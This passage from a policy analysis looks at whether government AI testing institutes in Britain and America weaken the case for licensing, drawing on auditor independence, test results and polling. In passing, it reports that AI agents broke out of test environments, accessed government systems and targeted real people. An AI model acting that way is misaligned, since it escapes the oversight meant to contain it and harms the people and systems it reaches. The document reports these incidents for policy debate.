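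The Atlantic Council also called for legislation and pointed out that the Commerce Department already had a testing agreement with Anthropic when it issued the order. On this argument, CAISI's existence is a reason to legislate, because voluntary testing was already in place and did not produce an orderly decision.

California's recommendations of November 2026 respond to the risk that auditors will lose their independence from AI developers. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The governor's expert panel wanted the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. It also suggested that officials could assign auditors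 to companies, whereas companies hire their own under the voluntary White House accord of September.

### Who cited a test result

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a government test result being used in policy arguments, though not to demand a veto. Ball and Frazier cited the simulated 32-step attack to show that Anthropic had not exaggerated the danger, then argued for a voluntary testing period. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary at the time, treated the result as a source of British influence. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that she said the evaluation had made other countries keen to work with AISI.

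eWeek came closer to using a result in favour of compulsion. After AISI reported that agents had targeted real people and systems, the magazine wrote that further incidents could strengthen the case for statutory testing. That was a journalist's assessment, though, and the government had made no such commitment.

The way AISI reports its results may help explain why they have played such a small part in the debate. The most persuasive evidence for a veto would be a case in which testers advised against a release, the developer went ahead, and people suffered harm. Out of caution, AISI neither endorses models nor gives verdicts on releases, so its published record cannot provide supporters of licensing with a clear case of this kind. CAISI's silence since June also deprives them of such an example.

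Supporters of stronger powers have relied more on incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that trust had suffered because AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Governor Newsom's announcement gave similar reasons, according to Random Lengths News. Many of these incidents happened during safety or security tests, mostly run by companies or their contractors, so problems during testing helped strengthen the case for regulation.

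### Public opinion and the missing comparison

Americans seem to want AI rules whether or not they have heard of CAISI. Wiblin reports that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that testing has reassured most of the public.

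The poll figures Wiblin cites don't show whether support for licensing has risen or fallen since testing began in 2023. He doesn't name the pollsters or give the exact questions, so nobody can reliably compare his figures with earlier ones. "Safety rules" could also mean anything from incident reports to licences. If the question asked about keeping rules, someone who wrongly believed that the government already approves AI models could have said yes and meant that the present system was good enough. A useful series of polls would ask the same question about licensing each year, in the same words, and ask separately whether people thought the government could already block a release.

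Even a clear rise in support for licensing would not settle whether testing crowds it out, because alarm over the summer's incidents could have increased support by more than testing reduced it. Alarm cannot be the whole explanation, because the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted approval powers since 2024 and published its report eight days before OpenAI disclosed the first incident. Ministers' language changed surprisingly little. Narayan was open to legislation in principle before and after the incidents but proposed none.

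There is also no Britain or America without a testing institute to use for comparison. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any such institute existed, which fits the critics' view that strong rules are easier to win when no weaker measure is in place. But Europe also has fewer leading AI developers to protect and a longer history of regulating products. Australia followed Britain's voluntary model and set up its own institute, according to ITPro, but its government now proposes to legislate a "Digital Duty of Care" for AI companies, the law firm TLT (2026) reports. A testing institute evidently does not prevent a government from planning binding rules, although a duty of care would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.
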